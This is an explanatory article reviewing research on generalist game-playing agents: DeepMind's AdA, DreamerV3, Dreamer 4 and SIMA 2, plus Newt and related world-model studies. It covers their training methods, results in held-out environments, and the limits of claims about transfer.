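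During training, a series had up to six trials, and AdA learned from the rewards in all of them. A policy that tries a combination in one trial and remembers the result in the next earns more reward than one that repeats its mistakes, so training reinforces that behaviour. Over billions of steps, the weights come to contain a procedure for learning from experience. The weights stay fixed during testing, and all further learning takes place in the network's memory. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

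In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the ingredients. With only one or two trials, AdA tried different pairs and either found the solution or destroyed the ingredients. With more trials, it went to the right objects and combined them more efficiently. By the eighth trial, its score was close to that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

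More trials improved AdA's final score on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. AdA also did as well on its first attempts as an agent trained only on single trials, so its ability to improve over trials didn't make those attempts worse.

AdA could also learn from a demonstration, which Gato could not do in an unfamiliar environment. Bauer and colleagues let a fine-tuned agent control AdA's body for the first trial. In the remaining trials, AdA typically did better than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the demonstrator. AdA had never trained with such demonstrations.

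### The comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues also recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-made tasks, after 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. People's memories can't be wiped between attempts, so each person played a given task only once, with a fixed number of trials, and the team compared the scores of different people. Each combination of task and number of trials had about 19 results.

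Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as fast, especially over the first few. This is the basis for the paper's claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale, which concerns the speed of improvement in these 30 tasks, not who plays better. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, and some tasks demanded very precise control. In one, the player had to combine eight objects on top of a high plateau without knocking any off. Only AdA could do this, even though all the rules were visible.

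AdA failed a task called Spacer Tool that people solved. The player has to bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it, so the player must push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks.

AdA and the human players also had very different experience before the test. AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, which at 7.5 steps a second is more than 400 years of play. The people had done 23 practice tasks, but they had also spent their lives handling objects, and many had played video games. AdA shows that an agent can learn quickly after slow training, but it leaves open whether the training itself can be fast.

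The paper describes AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", which may be too generous. A player with eight trials could use the first to gather information, even if it scored fewer points. But AdA scored almost the same on its first trial whether it had one trial or eight, although its input included the number remaining. The team points out that this may be the best policy in XLand, where exploring and scoring seldom conflict. It may also result from training on the rewards from every trial, which gives the agent little incentive to give up points in early trials.

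### Do larger networks and more tasks help?

The AdA study varied network size and the number of training tasks separately. The networks' transformers had between 6 million and 265 million parameters, and larger networks scored higher after the same number of training steps. Their advantage grew with the number of trials and was particularly large on harder tasks, so size seems to help more with adapting to a task than with playing it on the first try.

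Larger networks also need more computing power per step. When Bauer and colleagues gave each network the same total computation, the best was a medium-sized one with about 57 million transformer parameters. They suspect that inefficient software disadvantaged the largest networks, and when they counted only the computation used for learning, larger networks still did better. A network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, but clearly better when both began with distillation from a smaller teacher.

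To test the effect of more tasks, the team trained identical networks for the same number of steps on tasks drawn from a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion. The larger pool had about 12 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games. Agents trained on it scored higher on held-out tasks, particularly the harder ones, and the larger of the two network sizes tested benefited more. A large network trained on too few tasks apparently overfits to them.

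This helps answer the question left open by the 2021 fine-tuning results. Even 200 million tasks should be plenty for learning to walk and pick things up, so the extra benefit from 25 billion probably came from learning something less basic. But both pools and the test tasks came from the same generator, so the experiment supports only the claim that more tasks of one kind improve performance on unseen tasks of that kind. It doesn't show whether they help with anything else.

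The kind of task mattered too. The team trained another set of agents in a single empty room, with as many games as before and thousands of different starting positions for the objects. With this training, performance fell as networks grew beyond 42 million transformer parameters. With thousands of varied worlds, it kept improving up to at least 75 million, the largest size tested here. The two sets of agents had different teachers for distillation, so the cause is not certain, but the result suggests that a large number of tasks can't make up for a lack of variety among them.

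### How far does the skill reach?

One objection to XLand is that its billions of tasks are much alike. They all have the same physics, agent body and controls, and their objects come in three colours and four shapes. The agent never has to work out its goal, because it receives an exact one at every step.

The network receives its goal as a small table of numbers that identifies the objects, the relations and how they combine, although DeepMind says that players receive a text description. A reader commenting on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanation of the project on the forum LessWrong, warns that calling this input language makes the achievement easy to overestimate. The designers also built in some of the 2021 network's skill with new goals. One part of the network estimated the value of each "or" option separately, and the network received extra training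 in predicting which of the conditions in its goal were true.

The agents also coped with situations that their training excluded. The improvised ramp is one example. In another test, Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training, and it did almost as well as if it had started afresh. However, they suggest that the network's design may explain this, because its memory of the world is separate from its goal, so a new goal can replace the old one.

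No world in the 2021 training set contained a pit that a player couldn't climb out of. When the team put the agent beside a chasm it needed to bridge, the agent fell in and was trapped. AdA's failure in Spacer Tool is similar, because in training it could nearly always move an object by picking it up. Bauer and colleagues found that human demonstrations helped AdA a great deal in some tasks but couldn't overcome the limits of what it had trained on.

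The agents could thus handle new combinations of familiar parts, and AdA could discover hidden rules as long as they were of a familiar type. The agents tended to fail when a task broke a regularity that had held throughout training. These results are good evidence for the third of the five steps, new tasks in a familiar environment, and much stronger evidence than Gato's. They are not evidence for the fourth, because both teams tested their agents only in XLand. They also don't suggest that either agent could play an Atari game or do anything useful outside games.

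Training for longer probably wouldn't change this. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that AdA was already starting to run out of new things to learn, and that with ten times as much computation it would almost certainly stop surprising a human observer. On this view, further progress needs both a richer environment and a more capable agent. DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) moves in that direction. It practises in varied 3D games on tasks that a general-purpose language model proposes and scores, so it doesn't need a fixed grammar of goals like XLand's.

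## What does DreamerV3 show if it learns every task separately?

DreamerV3 is a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepMind that has learned more than 150 tasks, from simulated walking to Minecraft, with the same settings. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained a separate agent for each task, each with a new network that started from random weights. The network that plays Minecraft therefore can't use anything that another network learned in Pong, which puts DreamerV3, like AlphaZero, at the first of the five steps of evidence.

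The work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025. Press coverage blurred the distinction between an algorithm that can learn many tasks and a single trained network that can perform them all. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* presents DreamerV3 as a step towards machines that carry knowledge from one domain to another, and contrasts it with earlier "specialists", although each trained DreamerV3 network is also a specialist because it learns only one task. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard computer scientist quoted in the article, more accurately describes the achievement as a single algorithm that performs well on many different tasks.

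### Practice inside a world model

DreamerV3 trains three networks together. The world model predicts the results of actions, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor is the policy. The agent plays the game, stores what happened, and trains the world model on these recordings. At each step of a recording, the world model does the following:

1. An encoder compresses the observation, such as a small image, into a short code.
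2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, updates that memory using the previous code and action.
3. A predictor uses the memory alone to guess the current code.
4. Other parts use the memory and the code to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the original observation.

Training reduces the errors in these predictions. Once the predictions in step 3 are good enough, the world model can run without the game, using its own predicted codes in place of real ones. Hafner and colleagues call this imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and the cycle repeats for 16 steps. The actor and critic learn only from codes, so the program doesn't have to generate images during this practice.

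Sixteen steps is less than a second of Minecraft, so the critic has to account for everything later. Its training target at each imagined step is

return = reward + 0.997 × (5% of the critic's own estimate + 95% of the return at the next step)

with the critic's estimate standing in for the return at the end of the sequence. The actor then learns to favour actions whose return is higher than the critic expected. When DreamerV3 plays the real game, the actor simply picks an action, without the search that AlphaZero performs before each move.

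### Why one setting is enough

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually need retuning for each new domain, partly because rewards differ so much in size. Suppose a network that starts out predicting 0 has to learn a reward of 1 in one game and 10,000 in another. Its squared errors are 1 and 100,000,000, so a learning rate that suits the first game may be disastrous in the second. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

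symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.21, which reduces the squared errors to about 0.5 and 85. The sign lets the function handle negative numbers, and small numbers hardly change. An inverse function converts the network's output back to the original scale.

Compression alone gives the wrong average when rewards are uncertain. If an action earns 10,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, its average reward is 5,000. A network trained on the compressed values would learn their average, about 4.6, which converts back to just 99. DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards and returns by assigning a probability to each of a set of possible values, spaced further apart as they get larger, and averaging the uncompressed values weighted by those probabilities. In this example, that gives the correct 5,000. Training adjusts only the probabilities, so a large reward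 doesn't cause a large change to the weights.

The actor has a similar problem. It receives a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps it exploring, but the same bonus would be negligible in a game with returns in the thousands. DreamerV3 normalises the actor's learning signal:

signal = (return − critic's estimate) / max(1, S)

where S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. If S is 10,000, an action that earns 1,000 more than expected has a signal of 0.1. If S is only 0.01, the division is by 1, because magnifying tiny differences would mostly magnify noise before the agent has found any real reward.

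Hafner and colleagues removed techniques like these one at a time on 14 tasks. Average performance fell each time, but each technique mattered only for some tasks. A researcher working in one domain might therefore never find out that another domain needs a particular technique.

### Results across eight domains

DreamerV3 outperformed PPO, the main general-purpose alternative and a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in all eight domains, with fixed settings for both. It also matched or beat most of the algorithms tuned for a particular domain. On 57 Atari games, it outperformed MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns a model for planning, while using much less computation. In DM Lab, it outperformed two established agents with a tenth of their experience, although those agents weren't designed to save data. A specialised algorithm called EfficientZero still holds the record on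 26 Atari games with only two hours of play each, but its test conditions were easier in one respect.

Two of the domains use the same 20 simulated robot tasks, once with joint readings and once with images. DreamerV3 also loses in some games despite winning on average. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 preprint by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, reports a score of 384 in Breakout, against MuZero's 799. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with very rare rewards, DreamerV3 scored 1,852, below both PPO (2,368) and the human reference (4,753).

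### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3's most publicised test was finding diamonds in Minecraft. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone to make a stone one, smelt iron to make an iron one, and then find diamond ore deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to do this from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents, and every one found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. None of the agents trained with PPO or two other algorithms did.

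Finding one diamond during training is a much weaker achievement than finding them reliably. Hafner and colleagues report in the preprint that by the end of the 100 million steps, the agents obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, each lasting up to 30 minutes.

The researchers also made the game easier. Breaking a block normally means holding down the mouse button for up to 400 steps. An untrained agent choosing among 25 actions would do that by chance about once in 10⁵⁶⁰ attempts, so the researchers made blocks break within a few steps. Crafting an item took a single action instead of several mouse movements in a menu, and the agent received its inventory as a list of numbers.

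These changes matter for the comparison with VPT (Video PreTraining), an earlier OpenAI agent. OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft while recording their keys and mouse movements, and used the recordings to train a network that infers a player's actions from video. The researchers then used this network to label 270,000 hours of YouTube footage, trained a policy on the footage by behaviour cloning, and improved the policy by reinforcement learning. Over nine days of training, VPT needed 720 GPUs to reach diamonds, while DreamerV3 needed one. But VPT broke blocks at normal speed and crafted with the mouse, so the ratio of 720 to 1 overstates the gain in efficiency.

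The result is also weaker evidence of long-range planning than it looks. DreamerV3 earns a point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, so it doesn't have to work towards a goal 20 minutes away with no reward in between. It also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute ahead counts for less than 3% as much as an immediate one. The agent still had to discover how to reach each milestone, and to do so in a newly generated world every episode. This shows that it can generalise to new landscapes, but the rules were the same in all of them.

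### Cheaper specialists

DreamerV3 makes it easier to train another specialist. A team with a new simulator and a reward can run the algorithm unchanged on one GPU, instead of tuning it for months. But the compute needed per task doesn't fall as the number of tasks grows. The preprint reports 7.7 GPU-days for an Atari agent, so 57 games take about 440 GPU-days. This produces 57 networks, and combining their skills is a separate problem.

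DreamerV3's world models may not be reusable even within one game, although the world model looks like the natural part to share across tasks. The physics of a place stay the same when the goal changes, and DreamerV3 learns mostly from reconstructing its observations, which requires no reward. But when *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* froze DreamerV3's finished world models and trained new policies entirely inside them, the new policies scored lower than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games. In Pong, the world models tested often simulated the ball incorrectly. A strong agent can still come from a patchy model because, during normal training, fresh experience keeps correcting the model wherever the current policy goes.

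Broader experience seems to help. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), agents first explored without a task, driven by internal rewards such as curiosity. When the observations were joint readings, the resulting world models needed no further training to support new goals in the same environments, and they did so about as well as training directly on those goals.

In the 2025 paper, Hafner and colleagues name a single world model across domains as a direction for future work.

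### Dreamer 4: twenty tasks in one game

The next version moved in that direction, but only within Minecraft. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a transformer with 2 billion parameters, ten times DreamerV3's usual size. Dreamer 4 learned from the 2,541 hours of contractor recordings made for VPT and never played the real game during training. The team first trained a world model on the recordings, then trained the same network to predict the players' actions and rewards on 20 tasks, such as mining iron. Finally, they improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

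Dreamer 4 used an ordinary mouse and keyboard interface, including the crafting menus. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and got a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, which was trained on far more text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. The 0.7% isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 learned from human examples, used a harder interface and had twice as long per episode. It also followed a fixed sequence of task prompts towards the diamond, so the researchers supplied the overall plan.

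This is one network with 20 skills, which meets the second step of evidence, but the team didn't test the policy on a held-out task. They did test the world model in unfamiliar conditions. They trained it on video from all of Minecraft, but included the players' actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. In the Nether and the End, two regions that look very different, the model still got 76% to 80% of the benefit that a model trained with all the actions got from knowing them. It had apparently learned what "move forward" does in general. But it needed video of the regions, since a model trained without any video of the Nether predicted it poorly. The team trained a separate world model for real robots.

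### One world model for hundreds of tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) covered more domains with one agent, Newt. This single network of only 20 million parameters learned 200 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, walking bodies and Atari. Its predecessor, *TD-MPC2* (2023), covered 104 tasks in four domains, though not all in one network. Newt receives a written instruction for each task, predicts the consequences of possible actions in a compressed form, and uses those predictions to plan. It started with 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, then practised all 200 at once.

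Like Gato, Newt relied on specialists trained beforehand. Its demonstrations came from 200 separately trained agents, which together had used a billion steps of practice, ten times as many as Newt. Newt's average normalised score was 0.438 out of 1. In Atari and two other domains it often did little better than behaviour cloning, perhaps because, as Hansen and colleagues suggest, many Atari games share little beyond their controls. ScaleZero has a similar weakness in Atari. Its mean score was higher than that of separate specialists, but *One Model for All Tasks* reports that its median was lower, so a minority of games probably produced the gain.

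Newt's best result is on 20 held-out tasks, some with unfamiliar bodies. Without further training, it scored 0.192, against 0.013 for an untrained network. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, it reached 0.868, while a network that started from scratch reached 0.480. Unlike DreamerV3, Newt needed less practice on new tasks because it had trained on earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 200 earlier tasks were needed, and a few closely related ones might have been enough.

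Newt's instructions sometimes hurt its performance. When pushing an unfamiliar object, it succeeded 0.3% of the time if the instruction named the object correctly, and 21% of the time if the instruction wrongly called it a "cube", a word used in training. In pick-and-place tasks, the wrong name lowered success from 10.5% to zero. Each training task had only one fixed instruction, so the network had little chance to learn what individual words mean.

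Planning with a world model may not be what makes Newt work. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called MR.Q that learns to predict the next state and reward, but uses these predictions only to improve its network's internal description of the situation, not to plan. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains and transferred better to unseen tasks. Most of these comparisons stopped at 10 million steps, a tenth of Newt's original training. A simpler agent that doesn't learn these predictions also matched or beat Newt in the four domains where the team tested it, so part of the result may reflect Newt learning slowly early in training.

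### World models in unfamiliar environments

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tested a Dreamer 4-style model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 tasks, on ten tasks it had not seen. On average, its predicted video was less accurate than repeating the last frame. Given an unfamiliar maze, such a model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from training.

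Even so, planning with the model scored 0.276, against 0.118 for random actions. Fine-tuning on 50 recorded attempts per task raised this to 0.325 when the attempts targeted situations the model predicted badly, and to 0.362 when people supplied them. Combining all the data sources gave 0.390. Fifty attempts with random actions made the predicted video much more accurate, but the planning score was only 0.228. The model needs data from situations that matter for the task, which random play seldom reaches.

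Transfer is easier when the new environment resembles the old one. *GameWAM* (2026) tested a network trained on Minecraft in VoxeLibre, a similar block-building game, with no further training. The network chopped down trees in 85% of attempts and placed blocks in 80%, but killed a cow in only 10%. This is evidence for the fourth step, although the paper disclaims broad transfer and the researchers translated the controls. In robotics, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that a model that predicts video and actions together made some progress on ten tasks absent from its training.

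The clearest test of learning in new games is in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, November 2026). They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and identified 69 recurring rules in 20 of the games, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it. Each world model watched a recording of a person playing an unfamiliar game and predicted every next frame. A rule counted as learned once the model's accuracy on the squares changed by that rule rose to 80% and stayed there. Their own model, WARC, is a small transformer that can adjust all its weights after every step.

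| World model | Trained on other games first | Updates weights during the new game | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | 9% |
| WARC, frozen | Yes | No | 14% |
| WARC, from scratch | No | Yes | 49% |
| WARC | Yes | Yes | 81% |

Pretraining on other games gave WARC almost no advance knowledge of the new rules. It predicted under 4% of the affected squares correctly before it had seen a rule in action. But the pretraining made it much better at learning the rules, as the last two rows show. DreamerV3's poor result is partly explained by its design, because it was built to learn from up to millions of steps in one environment and these recordings are short. Even with pretraining, WARC needed about 80 examples of a rule to learn half of the 69 rules, and all the games share the same grid, colours and controls. When Onoda and colleagues used WARC to guide a simple exploration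 program, the program's official efficiency score on the public games tripled, mostly because of WARC's updates during play.

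## How well do SIMA and SIMA 2 act in games they never trained on?

Commercial 3D games differ from one another much more than the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 do. The player might dig for gold in one, fly between planets in another, and headbutt things as a goat in Goat Simulator 3. In 2024 DeepMind presented SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), a single network that carries out typed instructions in several such games. SIMA 2, built around a version of Google's language model Gemini, followed in late 2025. DeepMind tested both agents in games it had kept out of their training, so the results bear directly on the fourth step of evidence, in which a network performs tasks in an environment it never trained in.

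SIMA tries to carry out instructions that a user types, such as "climb the ladder", rather than to win the game. Its inputs are the instruction and the image on the screen, and its outputs are key presses and mouse movements. It gets no score or other data from inside the game, and commercial games don't pause while it computes its next action. These constraints make playing harder, but SIMA can attempt any 3D game that a person plays with a keyboard and mouse, without anyone having to build a new interface for it.

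### What SIMA learned from human players

SIMA learned by behaviour cloning from people, whereas Gato mostly imitated other trained agents. According to *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, contractors played in more than ten environments, seven of them commercial games and the rest built for research. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

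The team focused on instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out, because short behaviours are easier to reuse in other games. This leaves the planning to the user, who has to break a task like "build a house" into a long series of commands.

Imitation can also produce a network that ignores its instructions. If nearly every recorded player who stood by a tree with an axe chopped the tree down, the network can predict their actions well from the image alone. To counter this, the team ran the policy both with and without the instruction, and exaggerated the difference:

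adjusted score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without instruction)

The scores are the numbers the network gives possible actions before converting them into probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the agent is standing by a tree and the instruction is "turn left". Chopping scores 3.0 with the instruction and 3.5 without it, while turning left scores 2.5 with it and 0.5 without it. Without the correction, the agent would probably chop. With λ = 1, chopping falls to 2.5 and turning left rises to 4.5. The correction noticeably raised success in the three research environments where the team tested it.

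### A 67% gain over specialists

Commercial games don't normally report whether a player has done something like jump over a chasm. In two games, a program looked for on-screen messages that signal success. For many other tasks, the team used judges who had each played the game for at least 16 hours. Five judges usually rated each recording, and they failed an attempt if the agent did something irrelevant before completing the task. The evaluation had 1,485 tasks in total, across seven environments.

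SIMA outperformed single-environment specialists by an average of 67% on these tasks. This figure is relative, so if a specialist succeeded 30% of the time, SIMA would succeed about 50% of the time. The advantage was statistically significant in all seven environments. Each specialist had SIMA's design and the same data for its own environment, so the comparison properly measures transfer. The transfer was strongly positive, whereas Gato's in Atari was negative.

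The difference may arise partly because SIMA's games have more in common than Gato's tasks. Walking, looking around, opening menus and picking things up are useful in nearly all of them. A shortage of data may also contribute. A specialist trained on few recordings soon starts to memorise them, and recordings from other games help prevent this. The Goat Simulator 3 specialist, which had relatively little data, did best after only a third of the usual training, and the team used that version for the comparison. The advantage of training on several games might shrink if there were many more recordings of each. Paulo Rauber, an AI lecturer quoted in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that can play Goat Simulator*, thought the limited dataset was holding SIMA back.

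SIMA also benefited from training outside games. It processes the screen with two networks pretrained on large collections of images and video. Replacing these with a network trained from scratch lowered overall performance, though the drop was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments.

### Leaving out one environment at a time

To test SIMA in unfamiliar environments, the team trained more agents, each on all the environments but one, then ran each agent in the one it hadn't trained on. These agents nearly always did better than an agent that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat a specialist trained only on that environment. They could go down a hill or grab an object of a given colour, but they lacked the skills specific to the new game.

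The team points out a flaw in this experiment. Before training any of the agents, they fine-tuned the image networks on footage from some of the environments. An agent that had never acted in Valheim, for example, might still use an image network adapted to how Valheim looks. That footage didn't include Goat Simulator 3, and the agent trained without that game still did about as well in it as the specialist, so the transfer can't have come only from familiar images.

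That specialist had little data, so matching it is a fairly low bar. The specialist was better at interactions found only in Goat Simulator 3, while the agent that hadn't trained on the game was better at skills common to many games. The held-out agent did especially well in WorldLab, but WorldLab runs on the same game engine as the other research environments, and many of its tasks need only general skills.

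The main SIMA agent trained on Goat Simulator 3. MIT Technology Review describes the game as one that SIMA had never seen, but that is true only of the version trained for this experiment.

Even in a game it had trained on, SIMA was well below human level. It scored 34% on a set of No Man's Sky tasks, while experienced players scored 60%. An agent without language input scored 11%, presumably because the natural action in the game is sometimes the one the instruction asks for. Some of the human failures reflect strict judging, as when a player told to recharge a mining beam opened the starship menu first.

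### Putting Gemini in control

SIMA's language component was trained from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay recordings. Newt, the world-model agent, had a similar weakness. SIMA 2 avoids this by starting from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast general-purpose language model that already associates the word "campfire" with pictures of campfires and with gathering wood for them.

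SIMA 2 receives recent frames from the game and an instruction, and produces text in a fixed format that software converts into key presses and mouse movements. This text can also include a reply to the user or private reasoning. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and walked to it. It can also follow instructions in French or in emojis, although all its gameplay training was in English.

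*SIMA 2* describes training data that came mostly from human play in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. The team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its other abilities. Human recordings contain actions but no reasoning, so the team also had the larger Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to fit a small number of good recordings.

Reinforcement learning came next, using tasks that each consisted of a saved point in a game, an instruction, and a program to check the result. Contractors proposed most of the tasks by exploring from random points in the games. The team removed any tasks that a person couldn't finish in the time allowed, and used none from the held-out games.

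In the environments it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and came close to experienced human players. But the time limits favour the agent. Some are as short as three seconds, and people lost time because of lag or because they weren't paying attention at the start. People did better without the limits. SIMA 2 nearly matched them at handling objects but was further behind at gathering resources and combat. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, usually means creeping up from downwind and then attacking quickly.

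### ASKA and Minecraft

The team measured SIMA 2's success in two games it had not trained on, ASKA and Minecraft. ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. In Minecraft, they used 50 tasks from the MineDojo research suite, such as harvesting a resource or fighting a particular monster, each with 15 different starting conditions.

In ASKA, SIMA generally managed only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map. In Minecraft, it completed only two of the 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time. SIMA 2's overall success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA's in each game, but it still failed most of its attempts.

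The tasks are also hard for human newcomers. The team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft, gave them written instructions on the controls, and recorded their first attempts. These players succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 of the ASKA tasks and 19% on 16 of the Minecraft tasks. From these results, the team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a first-time human player.

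The team also cautions against reading much into the comparison, because people and agents failed for different reasons. People tended to run out of time, whereas the agents explored badly. The comparison also measures people at their weakest. The team counted only first attempts, because a person learns a new game's rules and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has much less scope to improve this way, because its memory is short and its weights don't change while it plays.

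Neither ASKA nor Minecraft is wholly unfamiliar to SIMA 2. ASKA has its own menus and rules, but like Valheim, one of the training games, it is a survival game with a Norse setting that involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting. Minecraft looks very different from the training games, but the web has a great deal of material about it. The team chose it partly for that reason, to see whether SIMA 2 could act on Gemini's knowledge of the game. ASKA went on sale only in June 2024, so it is the better test of how SIMA 2 plays a game that Gemini knows little about.

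SIMA 2 also played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction tool. None of the training games has such a tool. SIMA 2 worked out from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down the left mouse button. A person gave it instructions throughout, and the team reports no success rate.

### Where does the generality come from?

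SIMA 2 seems to need both gameplay training and Gemini. SIMA, which was trained on gameplay but didn't use Gemini, had only a few basic skills in ASKA and Minecraft. The team also connected ordinary Gemini models, without gameplay training, to the ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks and Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable effort on the prompts.

SIMA had trained on campfires in other games but couldn't apply the idea to ASKA's graphics. When SIMA 2 searched for a campfire in ASKA, it looked around, noticed something in the distance, and wrote, "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out." Its knowledge of what campfires look like probably comes from Gemini, and its ability to walk to one with a keyboard and mouse from the gameplay data.

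The experiments don't establish this division of labour, though. Besides using Gemini, SIMA 2 differs from SIMA in having reinforcement learning, synthetic reasoning and a slightly different set of games. The low scores for ordinary Gemini were measured in the training environments, not in ASKA or Minecraft.

A more informative test would fine-tune the same Gemini model on a single game and then run it in ASKA. If it did as well as SIMA 2, one game would be enough to learn the controls, and Gemini's general knowledge would explain the rest of its performance. A much worse result would mean that the variety of games matters too. The 67% gain suggests that it does, but that gain comes from the older SIMA design. The paper compares SIMA 2 with SIMA, ordinary Gemini models and people, but not with specialised agents. It therefore doesn't test the claim in DeepMind's announcement, also called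 *SIMA 2*, that the agent confirms one system can unify the capabilities of many specialised ones.

The interface also affects the scores. Gemini's 3.2% and 7.0% support a conclusion only about acting through a screen, keyboard and mouse, which is narrower than the team's conclusion that competent action in 3D worlds doesn't emerge from training on language and images. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that in 2026 a newer Gemini model finished Minecraft by writing programs to control its characters. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, computer scientist Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

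### The cost in mathematics and science

Fine-tuning a language model on key presses can damage its other abilities. The team therefore compared SIMA 2 with the same Gemini model before gameplay training, on three standard tests:

| Test | Change after imitating people | Change after reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
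| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These changes are relative, so a 19.5% fall would take a model from 60% of the science questions correct to about 48%.

The team calls the losses modest, and they are compared with those of some models that lost the ability to hold a conversation after training only on action data. But losing almost a fifth of a science score is not negligible, and it doesn't fit the team's conclusion that SIMA 2 acts fluently "without sacrificing the reasoning capabilities of its foundation".

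The table also bears on the fifth step of evidence, whether training on games makes a network better at something outside games. It compares one model with and without gameplay training, and all three scores were lower with it. SIMA 2 therefore provides no sign of a benefit, but this doesn't rule out one from some other kind of game training, because the team was trying to limit the drop in scores rather than to improve Gemini's mathematics.

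### Gemini Pro as the instructor

Flash-Lite is a weaker reasoner than Gemini Pro even before gameplay training. The team chose it because a larger model would be too slow to control a game in real time. To recover some of Pro's ability, they tried using the two models together. At regular intervals, Gemini Pro reviews the recent video and writes SIMA 2 an instruction. It also summarizes events so far and receives that summary the next time it runs, which gives the pair a longer memory than SIMA 2 has alone.

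In one demonstration, the pair built a campfire by following a diagram, which required gathering wood and stone, finding the right menu and keeping track of the steps. In another, a user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", and the agent stayed on the ground when later told to jump. The pair also played a guessing game in which the agent explored its surroundings and asked questions to work out which object the user had in mind.

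The team doesn't report success rates for SIMA 2 paired with Gemini Pro, so it is hard to tell how much Gemini Pro adds. A practical advantage of the pairing is that a better version of Gemini Pro can replace the old one without retraining SIMA 2, because planning and motor skill are in separate networks connected by English sentences.

### Practice without human players

SIMA 2 can also learn a new game without human recordings. The team set up a loop with three parts:

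1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current scene and proposes something that SIMA 2 could probably achieve from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score depends on whether SIMA 2 completed the task and on whether it avoided unnecessary actions.

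SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, and the loop repeats. Unlike XLand's task generator, the loop needs only video of the game, so in principle it can run in any game. However, the scores depend on how reliably Gemini judges video, so the team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

They first tried the loop in ASKA on a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or going to sleep in the shelter, without the task setter. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least a few hours. It had learned to recognise a rain collector and to put out a campfire.

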